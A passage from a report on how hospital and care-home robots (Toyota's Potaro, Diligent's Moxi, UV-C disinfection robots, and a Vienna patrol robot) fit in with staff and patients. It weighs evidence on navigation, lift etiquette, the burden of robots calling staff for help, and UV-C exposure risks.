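Staff at Odense liked their robots, which also stopped when they came too close to a person, though one laboratory worker complained, "He's too polite!" The corridors were wide enough for people to get past. The technical manager, who had built the robots on bought-in bases, aimed to start work on any fault within five minutes. He had also tested robots in the hospital's basement and concluded that they would not work there because of the narrow corridors, fast trucks and beds. His conclusion is good evidence that space matters, because the hospital and the manager were the same in both places,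 but it is one man's account of his own tests.

The Odense robots also took over work from porters, yet Tornbjerg Eriksen found both users and non-users pleased with them. This is limited evidence that losing a task is not enough to turn porters against a robot, because the Odense porters apparently had plenty of other work and her interviewees there were laboratory staff and the technical manager. The hospitals also differed in their loads, routes and support, so the comparison cannot show how much wide corridors would have helped without a dedicated manager.

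Even at Odense, one bystander had trouble getting a robot's behaviour changed. The smaller robot, whose sensors missed low objects, repeatedly knocked over a mail worker's parked scooter and scattered her letters. Unlike the laboratory staff, she evidently did not know whom to ring about a robot. She complained to the children's department, where the robot started its journeys, but the collisions continued. Tornbjerg Eriksen then told the technical manager, who immediately reprogrammed the robot to keep away from the wall at the trouble spots.

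### Waiting before the narrow part

Toyota Memorial Hospital in Japan has taken a different approach to the same problem. Its robot, Potaro, carries medicines, specimens and equipment. The accounts used here come from Toyota, which makes the robot and runs the hospital, so they may well leave out complaints like those Tornbjerg Eriksen heard from the porters.

When the project began in 2019, developers spent two weeks at the hospital watching nurses around the clock, and kept asking whether particular tasks were really nursing work. According to *The Mystery Box Bringing Toyota's Kaizen into Hospitals* (2022), published in Toyota's own magazine, Toyota Times, some nurses resented these questions from outsiders. The robot was still at an early stage then. The developers found that fetching and similar tasks took up 40% of a nurse's working time, and one senior nurse came to agree that nurses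 did not have to do them.

Early on, even the third-generation robot tended to stop or get lost, and Toyota Times reports that the hospital and the developers took nearly two years to agree on what was feasible. The robots gained turn indicators and announced their departures, so people could tell what they were about to do, but nurses still had to transfer the goods by hand because the cart was built into the robot. Toyota Times' *A Look Inside the Giant Hospital Staffed Entirely by Toyota Employees* (2025) describes a redesigned robot that picks up a separate cart and leaves it at its destination, so nurses no longer have to transfer the goods.

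Toyota's *Robots Carrying Medicine in Place of Humans!* acknowledges that test robots also got in the way. A robot and a bed needed about 2.3 metres to pass comfortably, but one corridor was about 2.1 metres wide. The robot's own sensors could not detect a bed on the far side of a door. By the time the two met, the robot might have had to back up more than 30 metres, which would have delayed the medicine and complicated the routes of the other robots.

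The developers therefore moved the decision to the corridor entrance. They installed 242 ceiling cameras along the robots' routes. Before entering a narrow stretch, a robot checks with a server, which analyses the nearby camera images for beds and large carts and signals the robot to go in or wait. Toyota's *Bring Potaro to Medical Sites as Soon as Possible!* explains that, to avoid meeting another robot head-on, each robot also stops at a marked waiting spot and obtains the right of way before it enters a corridor where two cannot pass.

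This is yielding rather than just stopping, and Toyota says the camera system does it for large objects several times a day. The Sønderborg lanes showed people where the robots were supposed to drive, but gave the robots no safe place to wait and no way of knowing when to use one. Toyota's solution is more demanding. The whole system took about four months to set up and requires cameras above corridors that patients use.

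Individual people were a separate problem. Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro* says that the earlier navigation software made the robot slow down and stop when something was in its path, and relied on staff to step aside. This caused little trouble in staff areas, because the staff knew how the robot moved and gave way to it, as people did with RobCab on the Swedish ward. When Toyota tried the robots in areas with many patients, who had not learned to give way, robots and patients often failed to pass each other smoothly.

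The developers then added sensors and software that estimate where people are and how fast they are moving. The new version slows down early to let people crossing its path go first, and starts changing its route about six metres before it meets someone coming the other way. In trials at the hospital, it handled crossing and passing without getting stuck, but often could not smoothly avoid people beside or behind it. Staff at a second hospital, where Toyota demonstrated the robot in March 2025, also noticed slightly unstable movements when it avoided people.

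By January 2026 the 24 robots had covered 27,000 kilometres, and 99% of their transports had succeeded. Toyota reports an average of 170 transports a day, so this would mean one or two failures daily. The success rate is impressive for delivery, but a trip presumably counts as a success if the goods arrive, no matter how many people had to stand aside on the way.

The camera system also does not determine who should go first. It recognises beds and carts and detects whether they are moving, but not how urgent their errands are, so a robot carrying medicine may have to wait for a cart of empty meal trays. Toyota says that staff sometimes want the robot to go ahead, and that judging when it should do so is future work.

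## Moxi in Washington State hospitals: lifts, help from staff and withdrawal

Diligent Robotics, a company in Austin, Texas, gave its delivery robot, Moxi, an arm that can press the lift buttons and open the doors that staff use, whereas Toyota installed ceiling cameras to tell its robots when to wait. The arm spares a hospital some building work, but Moxi has to use lifts and doorways around other people.

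According to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, published in June 2026, Moxi is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds (about 136 kilograms). It has storage compartments, one arm, LED eyes and a speaker in its face. In *The Hospital Robots among Us*, Nusbaum (2023) describes how Moxi used a security badge to open an automatic door in a Tacoma hospital, and how its round blue eyes then turned into pink hearts.

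Andrea Thomaz and Vivian Chu, who had both worked on social robotics at universities, founded Diligent in 2017 on the idea that a robot could manage busy hallways and be "socially intelligent" in responding to people. Thomaz told Nusbaum that Moxi's head turns towards whatever its arm is doing, so that people can see what it is working on, and that the arm stops if anybody comes too close. Parentology's *Meet Moxi, The Friendly Robot Nurse* reports that Diligent also programmed a "social lap" of the ward between tasks. But according to VentureBeat's *What Moxi the robot is learning from nurses in Texas*, the company deliberately limited the robot's sociability by restricting its access to patients' rooms and not designing it to chat.

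Most of these features help people understand the robot, but they do much less to help it interpret people's behavior. For example, a robot can show a nurse heart-shaped eyes without detecting that she is in a hurry.

### Three trials in Texas

The early evidence was favourable. *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020), a report for the American Nurses Association, describes month-long trials at hospitals in Dallas, Galveston and Houston, each on a single ward of 16 to 21 beds. Moxi brought supplies for new patients, delivered clean linen and took away dirty linen.

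The hospitals adapted their wards for the robot. In Galveston, staff standardised how they handled linen and supplies, and Moxi hung clean linen on door hooks and put dressings in drawers outside the rooms. In Dallas, the charge nurses, who run a ward during a shift, filled in a form listing what each patient needed, and Diligent's engineers used it to program the robot.

Diligent reported that Moxi completed more than 1,150 tasks in Houston and may have saved staff about three and a half hours a day. The Dallas hospital estimated that the robot saved each nurse about five minutes per patient. Staff said that no patient went without water while Moxi was there, and one was delighted that it "meowed at me with two hearts". Some patients suspected that its eyes were recording them. One member of staff said the day shift was too chaotic for the robot to manoeuvre on demand, so they had to wait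 until 11 a.m. for anything to happen. Waiting was considerate to people in the corridor, but it made the robot of little use during a busy part of the day.

Tietze and McBride visited each hospital for six to eight hours and asked staff open questions, such as what had worked well and what had not. They sorted 119 comments into 33 categories. Their percentages count categories instead of comments, so the 6.1% they report for problems with physical space, including bumping into the robot, means two of the 33 categories. It does not measure how many people complained.

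Diligent also collaborated with the association on the report, helped the hospitals choose the tasks, supplied data and had engineers at the trials. The hospitals had volunteered, and the project favoured places known for innovation and close to Diligent's office. Tietze and McBride say they designed the project as a case study "and not as a research study", and that its results may not generalise. The trials are decent evidence that people on a willing ward can enjoy a month with Moxi when engineers are on hand, but little evidence about whether they would still enjoy it in a second year.

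### Fourteen robots at MultiCare

MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington State, began using Moxi in 2023. The company had held 52 listening sessions with 1,000 nurses and learned that they spent too much time looking for supplies, according to *More Than a Helper*, by MultiCare executives Busick and Jackson. The first four robots went to Deaconess Hospital in Spokane to take over errands that filled 45 to 75 minutes of a shift (Elevator World, *Hospital Robots Launched in Washington State*, 2023). By May, Moxi had also reached Tacoma General and Mary Bridge Children's Hospital (Becker's Hospital Review, *MultiCare rolls out nursing aid robots to 2 hospitals*). Good Samaritan, in Puyallup, followed that summer. At the peak, MultiCare had 14 robots in five hospitals.

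Busick and Jackson write that in the first three and a half months the robots made 9,955 deliveries and saved staff 4.92 million steps. The executive director of the Washington State Nurses Association, the union that represents MultiCare's nurses, said in the Tacoma News Tribune's *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day* that the union did not oppose Moxi in principle, but that MultiCare was introducing new technologies without involving nurses. Both accounts could be true, because the executives may have asked nurses about problems in their work without asking whether a robot would solve them.

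Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan, noticed problems right away. She told Proof News that Moxi often got lost in the corridors and called for help when it had to press lift buttons. It went back and forth in front of the lift doors because it could not tell which lift to take, and it spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot.

Lapkin and her colleagues did not use Moxi for blood samples, because if a sample reached the laboratory too late, they would have to take blood again from a critically ill patient. Another nurse there said they used Moxi most often to send candy to other floors. Nurses also dressed it in a wig. At Tacoma General, the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost completely stopped using it by the end.

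Good Samaritan gave up the robot in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025, though other accounts differ. The Nurse.org article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* says that MultiCare had ended the programme by early 2025. Nodell (2026) says in *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot*, a mock obituary in the union's newsletter, that the hospitals used Moxi for less than two years. The later date for Tacoma General is more credible, because Proof News quotes an August 2025 email in which managers there wrote that "utilization of the robots was not extensive".

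### The nurse in the corner of the lift

A nurse at Tacoma General, who feared retaliation and asked not to be named, told Proof News that a colleague was in a lift when Moxi got in and "kind of wedged her into a corner". The colleague could not get out at her floor, so she had to ride up to Moxi's floor, wait for it to leave, and come back down.

The account is second-hand, and it leaves unclear how big the lift was and whether the robot touched her. Even so, the robot clearly broke the usual expectations for taking a bulky load into a lift. People with such a load check that there is enough room before entering an occupied lift, and wait for the next one if there isn't. Once inside, they leave the other passengers a way to the door. If they can't, they step out at another passenger's floor, let that person pass and get back in.

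The nurse would have been free if Moxi had moved out of the lift. A porter with a linen cage might well have squeezed in and blocked her too, but would have backed out as soon as the doors opened at her floor. She could also have told a porter that this was her stop. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) notes that Moxi does not understand spoken instructions, so telling the robot would probably not have helped.

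The robot blocked the nurse without hitting her, so a system designed only to prevent collisions would not have corrected its behaviour. Stopping may have been part of the problem. It is the right response when someone comes too close to a moving arm, but people in a lift are always close, and the nurse needed the robot to move. The robots in the Danish basement also blocked people by stopping, but people in a corridor can at least turn round. The nurse probably lost only a few minutes, but that delay could have mattered a great deal if she had been answering an emergency call.

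A robot could avoid this by taking only empty lifts. But in a busy hospital it might wait a long time for one, then keep staff waiting while it rode alone. Porters in Aabenraa were already pressing emergency stop buttons to keep robots from occupying the lifts. The robot could instead roll out whenever the doors opened at another floor, then roll back in after anyone leaving had passed. This would take longer and need a clear landing, but the robot would not have to guess who wanted to get out. A large button on its body that made it back out would be simpler still, if a person in the corner could reach it.

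### How often may a robot ask for help?

It is acceptable to ask a passing colleague to press a lift button when your hands are full, because the favour takes a second, people seldom need it, and they expect to return it. According to the nurses, Moxi needed help often, and it could not return the favour. Its calls at the lift, like the Tug's announcements, also reached people who had nothing to do with the delivery.

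MultiCare's figures work out to about 490 steps saved per delivery, or roughly five minutes of walking at 100 steps a minute. If a staff member spends a minute freeing the robot, the delivery still saves about four minutes. Freeing it five times during one delivery would cancel the saving, as would walking the whole route with it. Nodell writes that the robots needed an escort between floors and so never saved a meaningful amount of time.

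This arithmetic favours the robot because it treats all minutes as equal. The person who stops to help loses her place in another task, and the delivery may benefit a different ward. Even one request can be too many for a nurse working out a dose, whereas someone waiting for the same lift as the robot would hardly mind. Whether a request is acceptable therefore depends on whom the robot asks as well as how often, and a robot that cannot tell these two people apart should ask neither if it has an alternative.

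Diligent's subscription included human handlers as an alternative to help from hospital staff. Nusbaum reports that they turned up in emergencies with repurposed PlayStation controllers and steered the robot. This arrangement is considerate to nurses because the robot's problems go to someone whose job is to solve them. But Lapkin says that Moxi eventually needed a handler to go with it, which became a running joke, and she could not see the point of a robot that always had a person with it.

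Laurel Riek, the robotics researcher who wrote about the dishwasher robot, told Proof News that health workers inevitably end up babysitting such machines, for example by charging their batteries or freeing them when they get stuck. When several wards share a robot, there is also no one in particular responsible for it. Georgadarellis and colleagues saw how nurses treated shared equipment at a large teaching hospital in New England, where the emergency department had spent $23,000 tethering cables together so that nobody would take them. After about two weeks, people had cut many of the cables free with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their own patient first, even at other nurses' expense. Nurses with that priority will reasonably walk past a robot that is calling for help with another ward's linen.

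On the same wards, a nurse writing up notes may hear a bed alarm, a bank of monitors and several conversations at once. Georgadarellis and colleagues point out that an alarm's volume and tone may not match its urgency. A robot's spoken request competes with all these sounds for attention, although it is probably the least urgent.

Diligent says it improved its robots' use of lifts, and in 2024 it announced that Moxi had completed more than 100,000 lift rides autonomously. This is an achievement for a robot that has to press the buttons itself. But to judge the burden on staff, a hospital would also need to know how many rides required help and how many people the robot asked before someone helped.

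### Why MultiCare gave up the robots

Scott Thompson, MultiCare's spokesperson, told Proof News that the company had learned a lot, including "what worked well and where adjustments were needed". According to the Nurse.org article, he explained that the cost did not match the robots' usage. Thomaz replied that MultiCare was an important early partner that had helped Diligent refine the robot's use of lifts. She said that Diligent had kept engineers at the hospitals for an extended period and hoped to work with MultiCare again when its next robot was ready.

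Low usage may have had causes other than rude behaviour by the robots. Nurses at Good Samaritan and Tacoma General already had pneumatic tubes, which blow small containers between fixed points in the building, so Lapkin thought Moxi made no sense. Thomaz answered that the robot can handle bulkier loads and deliveries with several stops, which tubes cannot. That is a fair point about linen or equipment, but less so about blood samples, one of the loads MultiCare had introduced Moxi to carry. Deaconess had no tube system, so the robots could probably help more there.

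Unreliable navigation explains many of Moxi's other problems. If Moxi had never got lost and had always found the right lift, nurses might have trusted it with samples, and it would have needed few handlers and made few calls for help. It could still have trapped someone in the corner of a lift. But a robot that followed every social norm and kept getting lost would hardly have lasted any longer. The norm violations made Moxi more annoying, but they were probably not the main reason for its withdrawal.

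Ruth Gelbach, another Good Samaritan nurse, said the robot arrived during union contract negotiations, when nurses who could not take their breaks were asking the hospital to hire "break nurses" to relieve them. To her, buying robots implied that they were worth spending money on and the nurses were not. MultiCare said it had brought in Moxi to support nurses. Its nursing director, June Altaras, told Nusbaum that the robot was not replacing anyone, but she also said that it cost less per hour than any MultiCare employee.

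Gelbach objected to the hospital's priorities, and that objection would have applied even if the robot had worked perfectly. The dispute may also have made nurses more willing to complain about the robot, and the union had an interest in publishing an obituary that called for investment in safe staffing. But the managers, who had an interest in defending their purchase, also concluded that people were not using the robot enough.

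### Reddit and the other hospitals

Stephanie Tulk Jesso, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, searched Reddit for nurses' opinions of Moxi. Proof News reports that all 19 users who claimed direct experience of the robot were negative about it. These posts cannot show what share of nurses dislike Moxi. The users chose to post, often presumably because something had annoyed them, and nobody can check where they worked or whether several of them came from the same hospital. Nineteen is also a small number compared with the more than 400 nurses on the 11 wards where just one pilot, at the health system ChristianaCare, was to begin, according to the American Nurses Association's *CONCERN Implementation Toolkit*.

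*The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare* (Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same investigation found neutral views of another robot, the Tug, which the oncology staff had kicked. So Reddit users do not condemn every hospital robot. One nurse told Nusbaum that Moxi was "kind of a Roomba with a face". That friendly face and a promise of social intelligence may have led Reddit users to expect more from Moxi.

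Tulk Jesso and colleagues also write that neither robot had any peer-reviewed evidence of its usefulness. This is too broad for the Tug. Summerfield and colleagues' intensive care study found that the robot made extra work for nurses but, as Georgadarellis and colleagues note, it also found that the robot shortened several stages of getting medicines to the units. For Moxi, they cite the Texas report and another pilot. The other pilot found that Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than staff had estimated from experience, but an estimate of that kind is a weak basis for comparison.

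By June 2026, Diligent reported that nearly 100 Moxi robots had worked in more than 25 hospital systems and completed over 1.3 million tasks. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi, and five confirmed that they still used it. The other nine did not reply and may still have been using it.

Serve Robotics, which makes food delivery robots, bought Diligent in January 2026 for $29 million. Investors had put more than $100 million into Diligent, so the price suggests that the business had disappointed them, but it doesn't explain why. Serve's chief executive said the purchase would bring in data on indoor navigation, which the nurses at Good Samaritan had considered a weakness of Moxi.

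Other hospitals still use Moxi. Providence, another health system with hospitals in Washington, put two of the robots in its Centralia hospital in 2024 (Providence, *Moxi collaborative robot has arrived*, 2024). According to Vedantam's *Serve Robotics Rolls into Hospitals* (2026), Providence was also among the first to receive the second-generation model. In December 2026, the medical technology company BD announced that it was exploring pharmacy robotics with Diligent (BD, 2026).

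### Which errands suit a robot

Georgadarellis and colleagues help to explain why a robot can fail at an errand that sounds simple. Their observer, a mechanical engineer, spent 53 hours over 16 sessions following nurses in an emergency department, intensive care units, a surgical preparation and recovery area, and a general ward. They identified 78 barriers to using robots and grouped them into 20 themes. Few robots were in use there, so the study mainly describes the conditions a robot would meet.

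In one session, a nurse searched a supply closet for five to ten minutes for a stopcock, a small valve for a drip line, and did not find one. Elsewhere, a nurse educator had a list of everything in the supply room but did not know what some items were because the labels gave only shelf codes. A patient using a walking frame to get to the toilet asked for a wheelchair halfway there. The wards had different layouts, and the Wi-Fi did not reach the corners of the emergency department.

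Georgadarellis and colleagues prefer background roles for robots because bedside work depends on interruptions and changing priorities, which robots cannot yet sense or interpret reliably. They consider physically structured tasks the most feasible. A hospital might describe both carrying a packed box between known places and finding the stopcock as fetching supplies, but by this standard only the first suits a robot. The Texas hospitals had recognised the difference when they packed the supplies for new patients into standard boxes in advance.

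This advice is inferred from the obstacles reported, since the study did not test robots on different tasks. The study also covered only day shifts, so a robot might work better in a quiet corridor at night than the findings suggest. Managers helped to choose which nurses the observer followed.

Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that a nurse walking down a hallway may see a patient struggling or hear someone gasping, which a delivery robot would miss. Tietze and McBride argue nearly the opposite, that a robot improves safety because nurses who don't have to run errands can keep their eyes on their patients. Who is right probably depends on the route. A nurse can see her patients while fetching linen from the end of her own ward, but not while she is down at the pharmacy. Longer trips are therefore better suited to a robot, and in a hospital with several floors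 they usually involve a lift.

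## Ultraviolet disinfection robots: clearing and entering a room

A disinfection robot avoids most of these encounters because it does its main work in an empty room. The social difficulty is getting everyone out and keeping them out.

The robot is usually a wheeled column of lamps that emit ultraviolet-C (UV-C), a short-wavelength light that damages the genetic material of bacteria, viruses and fungi. Dirt blocks this light, and shadowed surfaces receive less of it, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes such a device as intended for use after cleaning and disinfection in its *De Novo Classification Request for LightStrike+*. In *Effectiveness of ultraviolet–C robots in isolation room disinfection*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead ran the robot before cleaning on a Taiwanese isolation ward, to protect the cleaners from infection.

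In *Exploring the Applicability of Robot-Assisted UV Disinfection in Radiology*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2021) compared four existing ultraviolet disinfection robots and found that only one could drive itself. Staff have to push the other three into place, so those are robots only in a loose sense.

Ultraviolet light appears to prevent infections. *Reducing Morbidity and Mortality Rates from COVID-19, Influenza and Pneumococcal Illness* summarises a trial in nine US hospitals of patients who moved into rooms where the previous patient had carried a resistant or otherwise troublesome organism. There were 51.3 cases of the targeted organisms per 10,000 patient days when staff used standard disinfectant, and 33.9 when they added ultraviolet light.

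The same light reddens the skin and damages the surface of the eye. According to *Changing Incidence and Characteristics of Photokeratoconjunctivitis During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the eye pain typically starts 6 to 12 hours after exposure. *Corneal Subbasal Nerve Recovery in an Acute Case of Ultraviolet Keratitis* describes a woman who spent five to ten minutes near a UV-C lamp that someone had left on in a laboratory hood. About five hours later, she had severe pain and blurred vision in both eyes.

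A robot's lamps can do harm much faster. ECRI's *Avoiding Misuse of UVC Room Disinfection Technology*, guidance from a patient-safety organisation, gives the limit for human exposure as 3 millijoules per square centimetre in eight hours. In *The use of a UV-C disinfection robot in the routine cleaning process*, Füszl, Zatorska and colleagues (2021) tested a robot in Vienna. According to its manufacturer, it delivers 2.7 millijoules per square centimetre every second at a distance of one metre. A person standing there would reach the limit in just over a second. At three metres it would take about ten seconds, because the intensity falls with the square of the distance. A nurse who cut through the room to fetch her bag would feel no pain until that night, and might not connect it with the robot.

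### One room, from request to return

Studies of these robots describe the safety rules in some detail but contain little about manners, so the right-hand column of this table is mostly inferred from how people on a ward usually treat one another.

| Step | Safety or technical rule | Unwritten expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting the room | Staff identify the rooms that need treatment | Cleaners warn the nurses before holding up a bed |
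| Moving people out | Nobody without protection stays | Someone the patient knows asks, and says how long it will take |
| Preparing the room | Surfaces face the lamps | Nobody opens a person's drawers without permission |
| Confirming that it is empty | Someone checks the whole room, including the bathroom | They knock on the bathroom door first |
| Closing it | Staff shut the doors and put up a warning | Colleagues go another way |
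| Exposure | The lamps run for the set time | The ward does not press the operator to cut it short |
| Stopping if someone enters | A sensor turns the lamps off | Whoever came in tells the operator |
| Handing it back | The lamps are off before anyone returns | The operator puts everything back and tells the ward |

Hospitals mostly use the robot after a patient has left the room for good, so staff often have no one to move out. When a patient is still there, the patient's nurse is in a better position than a cleaner to ask them to leave, because the nurse knows whether they can walk and where they could wait comfortably. ECRI notes that cleaning departments often manage these devices, but a cleaner who told a patient to get out of bed would probably be overstepping, even with a sound safety reason. None of these studies records how staff put the request to a patient.

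Preparing a room for ultraviolet disinfection can be intrusive. *Evaluation of an ultraviolet room disinfection protocol* (Kovach, Taneli and colleagues, 2017) describes how staff at a US nursing home opened the drawers and closet doors and turned the telephone and call button towards the lamps. The residents had already been discharged, so this intruded little on their privacy. In an occupied room, staff would be opening a current resident's drawers and wardrobe. They would also need to put the call button back within reach, or the next resident might be unable to call for help.

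A member of staff has to check that the room is empty, because a motion sensor may miss someone who is asleep behind a curtain and not moving. This rule can allow an exception for the operator. In a UK hospital trial described in *Development and Demonstration of a Wireless Ultraviolet Sensing Network for Dose Monitoring*, the operator wore a visor and gloves for protection from the light, and a sign on the only door kept everyone else out.

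Some devices also have a door sensor. *Evaluation of an automated ultraviolet radiation device for decontamination of Clostridium difficile* (Nerandzic, Cadnum and colleagues, 2010) describes how the operator of the Tru-D, a lamp tower that one person can move, leaves the room, shuts the door and attaches a sensor to its frame. Opening the door ends the cycle, which protects the person who opens it but makes the ward wait longer for the room.

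*The in situ efficacy of whole room disinfection devices*, a literature review, reports that disinfecting a single room takes about 50 minutes with a stationary device and 10 to 20 minutes with a moving robot. People can go back in as soon as disinfection finishes.

### Two waiting areas in Vienna

Füszl and colleagues tested their self-driving robot in two outpatient waiting areas at Vienna General Hospital, one for ear, nose and throat patients and one for oncology, between 23 July and 2 August 2020. On nine days, they took samples before manual cleaning, after it, and again after the robot had run. Each cycle lasted 20 to 25 minutes. They don't report how many cycles the robot completed, but the nine days of sampling imply at least nine.

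Of 64 surface samples, 32 had a low germ count after manual cleaning and 62 did after the ultraviolet light. The researchers also placed in the room culture plates of *Candida auris*, a yeast that resists many disinfectants, but the standard cycle did not reliably kill it.

Running the robot was harder. An installer had mapped each area in advance, and the furniture then had to stay in exactly the same place, which is difficult to ensure in a waiting area. The operator had to intervene when somebody had moved the furniture, the programming was imprecise, the internet connection failed or the robot detected movement. Füszl and colleagues do not say how often each happened.

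The movement came from people who were not supposed to be there. The team had cordoned off the area and put warning signs on the doors, but struggled to keep out health workers returning to their night-shift rooms nearby, and other people also went in and out. Füszl and colleagues remark that "this is normal in the hospital reality". Staff who walk that way every night have good reason to think of it as their route, and obeying the signs means giving it up for 20 minutes at the end of a long day.

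Füszl and colleagues concluded that the robot was not ready for routine use. They report no complaints, but they did not interview staff or patients, so their account of the disruption comes only from the people running the trial. A ward bedroom might be harder to clear than a waiting area but easier to close, since it often has only one door.

### Ten more minutes

The nine-hospital trial gives a better idea of how these devices are used in daily work. *Implementation Lessons Learned From the Benefits of Enhanced Terminal Room (BETR) Disinfection* (Anderson, Knelson and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff used them in 16,220 of 18,411 eligible rooms (88%) over 28 months, despite negative views among nurse managers and pressure from bed control, the staff who assign patients to beds. The researchers tracked compliance and reported it to the hospitals, so a hospital without that monitoring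 might well treat fewer rooms.

Dukes, Hockett Sherlock and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and barriers for the use of ultraviolet-C disinfection*, interviewed 34 staff at 22 US veterans' hospitals. One head of cleaning recalled that nurses "would get mad" because the light added ten minutes to cleaning a room. Ten minutes is a short wait for a safer room, but a nurse with a patient on a trolley in the corridor has to explain the delay, and neither of them can see the infection it might prevent.

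The cleaning managers at that hospital assigned cleaners to particular units so they could learn how the nurses worked, and taught the nurses what the cleaners did. This did not speed up the machine, but it let the two groups plan for the extra time. Dukes and colleagues interviewed cleaning and infection-control staff, so their account of the nurses' anger is second-hand, and nurses might describe the reconciliation differently.

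Employees also worried about the smell, eye injuries, sunburn and ozone, especially when the devices were new. Dukes and colleagues report these as concerns, not as confirmed injuries. One hospital had stopped using ultraviolet light altogether, and another had stopped using it in patient rooms. Impatience on the wards was part of the problem, but leaders' doubts about whether the light worked also contributed to some of the discontinuations.

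The testing that comes with the robot can also strain relations with cleaners. Casini, Tuvo and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of an Environmental Cleaning Protocol in Hospital Critical Areas*, evaluated a robot at an Italian teaching hospital and found that 15 of 20 surfaces in a ward room had more bacteria after manual cleaning than before. An audit showed that the cleaning contractor was washing cloths from different areas together and leaving chemicals unsealed. The hospital needed to know this, but cleaners could reasonably see the robot as the start of an inspection. At one of the veterans' hospitals, infection-control staff had tested every room and criticised the cleaners' work. Relations improved after the cleaners took over the testing.

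In radiology, the delay affects people waiting to use the room. McGinn and colleagues visited two Irish hospitals in March 2020, and staff at one had considered ultraviolet devices. They expected the devices to add to the cleaning time, because nobody could prepare for the next patient until the robot had finished. Manual disinfection had already cut the scanners' capacity from four or five patients an hour before the pandemic to one COVID patient an hour. A robot could still help if it finished sooner than the cleaners, even with staff waiting outside.

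### Recorded exposures

Few public reports describe people being exposed to these robots. In the clearest case, at least eight media workers suffered eye injuries at an impromptu demonstration in Baguio City in the Philippines (BusinessMirror, 2020). The company that had brought the robot to the city apologised, saying it had thought its precautions were sufficient "when the press asked to switch the robot on" (quoted by GMA News).

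The company evidently knew that the light called for precautions, but it turned the robot on to oblige its guests. The same could happen in a hospital, where a cleaner may find it awkward to refuse a senior doctor who only wants to fetch something from the room. An automatic cut-off helps because the cleaner does not have to argue with the doctor.

Comparable accounts from working wards and counts of aborted cycles are hard to find. Injuries may be rare, since hospitals take precautions and the sensors stop the lamps, but hospitals may also fail to report them. In a presentation to the FDA, *Ultraviolet Device Use in the Health Care Environment*, the Association for the Health Care Environment asked for clarity on how to report adverse events. Symptoms are also delayed, so someone could easily go home, wake up with sore eyes and blame something else.

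Regulators have begun to treat human exposure as a specific risk. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Classifies Whole-Room Microbial-Reduction Devices as Class II for Enhanced Regulation* reports that the FDA's controls for these devices now include safeguards that prevent them from running in an occupied room.

### Where conflict remains

Ultraviolet disinfection robots probably cause fewer social conflicts than delivery robots, because once the door closes there is nobody to yield to or interrupt. If someone does appear, the robot should stop and turn off its lamps, which removes the danger, whereas a delivery robot that stops in a corridor may block the way. Staff who push a disinfection robot into place can also apologise and move it aside, but a self-driving one faces the same corridor problems as the robots in the Danish basement.

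No study here compares the two kinds directly, though, and researchers who evaluate disinfection robots have mostly studied their effect on germs. Kovach and colleagues followed a 160-bed nursing home for a year in which staff treated rooms after 247 discharges and disinfected the dining and activity rooms every week. They do not report what residents or staff thought of it. The health benefit is also uncertain. Hospital admissions for infection fell to 15 that year, but they had already dropped from 43 in 2012 to 27 in 2013, before the device arrived, and the study had no comparison home.

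Shared rooms are the hardest to clear. Casini and colleagues consider UV-C unsuitable for rooms with several beds because the other patients would have to leave too. If one of them were too ill to move, staff could not use the robot in that room. In a four-bed room, three patients might have to leave so that the robot could disinfect after the fourth was discharged.

In March 2024 Xenex, which makes the LightStrike robots, began recalling 377 units of the blackout curtains it sold for use with them (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall LightStrike Blackout Curtains*, 2024). According to RecallCheck, which reproduces the reason for the recall, the company no longer recommended the curtains as protection for a bystander on the other side of the same room. Possible effects included reddened skin, a feeling of sand in the eyes, nausea and headache. People on a ward treat a drawn curtain almost as a wall,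 so a patient behind one might reasonably assume they were safe.

McGinn and colleagues built a prototype called Violet with a weaker lamp and a metal shield behind it, which limits the light to one part of the room. They suggest that people could then work elsewhere in the room if staff used the robot as intended. This idea needs testing on wards where people do not always stay on the shielded side. The developers' affiliations included Trinity College Dublin and Akara Robotics, a robot company.

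In care homes, it may be easier to wait for residents to go out. *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces* (Milner, Memic and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach in Cleveland that used lamps on poles instead of a robot. The lamps emitted far-UV-C, a shorter wavelength that is thought to be safer for people, and paused whenever someone came within range. The researchers left residents' books, magazines and other belongings in place. After two hours, counts of disease-causing bacteria were 71% lower. The method suited the ten participants, who could all walk and had their own rooms, but it would do little for a resident who seldom leaves bed.

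## Robots among care-home residents: a Vienna trial and robot pets

A companion robot's job is to be with residents, so it cannot wait for them to leave the room. Many of these residents have dementia and may not know what the robot is.

The Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a care hospital in Vienna, had about 350 residents and 465 staff when researchers first brought a robot there in 2014. The robot was part of STRANDS, a European project that aimed to run robots for weeks in ordinary buildings while they learned the local routines. It was a green cone 1.75 metres tall, with a transparent head and big, blinking blue eyes. It drove around the ground floor, past a cafeteria, a hairdresser and a chapel, and met porters pushing beds, residents with walking frames and nearly everyone arriving for work.

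### Fifteen days on the ground floor

The first trial lasted 15 days. The robot patrolled during office hours, checking that certain doors were closed and a fire extinguisher was in place. Twice a day it stopped in the lobby and invited passers-by to read about the project on its touchscreen. When it lost its way, it called for help and displayed a message asking people to push it back to the middle of the corridor.

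A researcher sat near the lobby for half an hour each morning and afternoon and noted 226 encounters in 12 hours. The team also interviewed ten staff members and sent all employees an online questionnaire, which 70 returned. Most residents were too ill to answer questions about the robot, so the evidence about them comes almost entirely from what they did and how they looked while doing it.

Residents, visitors and staff mostly looked interested in the robot. They greeted it, waved to it, told it their names and asked for its own. It could not understand speech, and some people grew frustrated when it never answered. Older people had to lean in to read its small print and hear its faint voice. As the days went by, people still came up to the robot, but they left when they saw it had nothing new to tell them.

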